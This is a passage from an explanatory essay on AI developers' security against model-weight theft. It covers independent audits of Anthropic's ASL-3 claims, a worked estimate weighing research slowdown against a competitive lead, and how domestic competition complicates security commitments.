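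Audits would address Anthropic's complaint about reviewers who lacked access, because an auditor could read the six hidden caveats, test the controls and publish a rating without publishing the details. Developers can arrange some of this themselves. Thezvi notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not. A compulsory audit would remove that choice, but it would still need a precise standard, because two honest auditors who read "insider" differently could reach opposite verdicts on whether the same data centre meets ASL-3.

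### What stronger security costs in research time

Mehta reports Rosen's view that better protection would require the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control over suppliers and restrict employees' access to sensitive information. All of these measures could slow the development of new models.

A developer can compare the research slowdown caused by stronger security with the lead it wants to protect. Suppose a company is nine months ahead of a foreign rival, a theft would wipe out the whole lead, and level 4 security would slow research by 10%, or 1.2 months of progress a year. On competitive grounds alone, the security is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by more than 1.2/9, or about 13 percentage points. If the lead were only three months, the reduction would have to be more than 40 points.

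This overstates the loss from theft in one respect, because the company would keep its training methods and the thief would still need chips to run the model. It also leaves out misuse of the stolen copy, which doesn't depend on the size of the lead.

Domestic competition makes the company's choice harder, because a developer that slows down alone may lose its lead to a US rival, whose less protected model may then be the one worth stealing. Anthropic has built its policy partly around this problem. In February 2026, according to Blockchain News, it separated the commitments it would keep whatever others did from those it thought the whole industry should adopt. A legal requirement for every US developer would stop them from gaining an advantage over each other by skimping on security, but developers abroad could still gain one.
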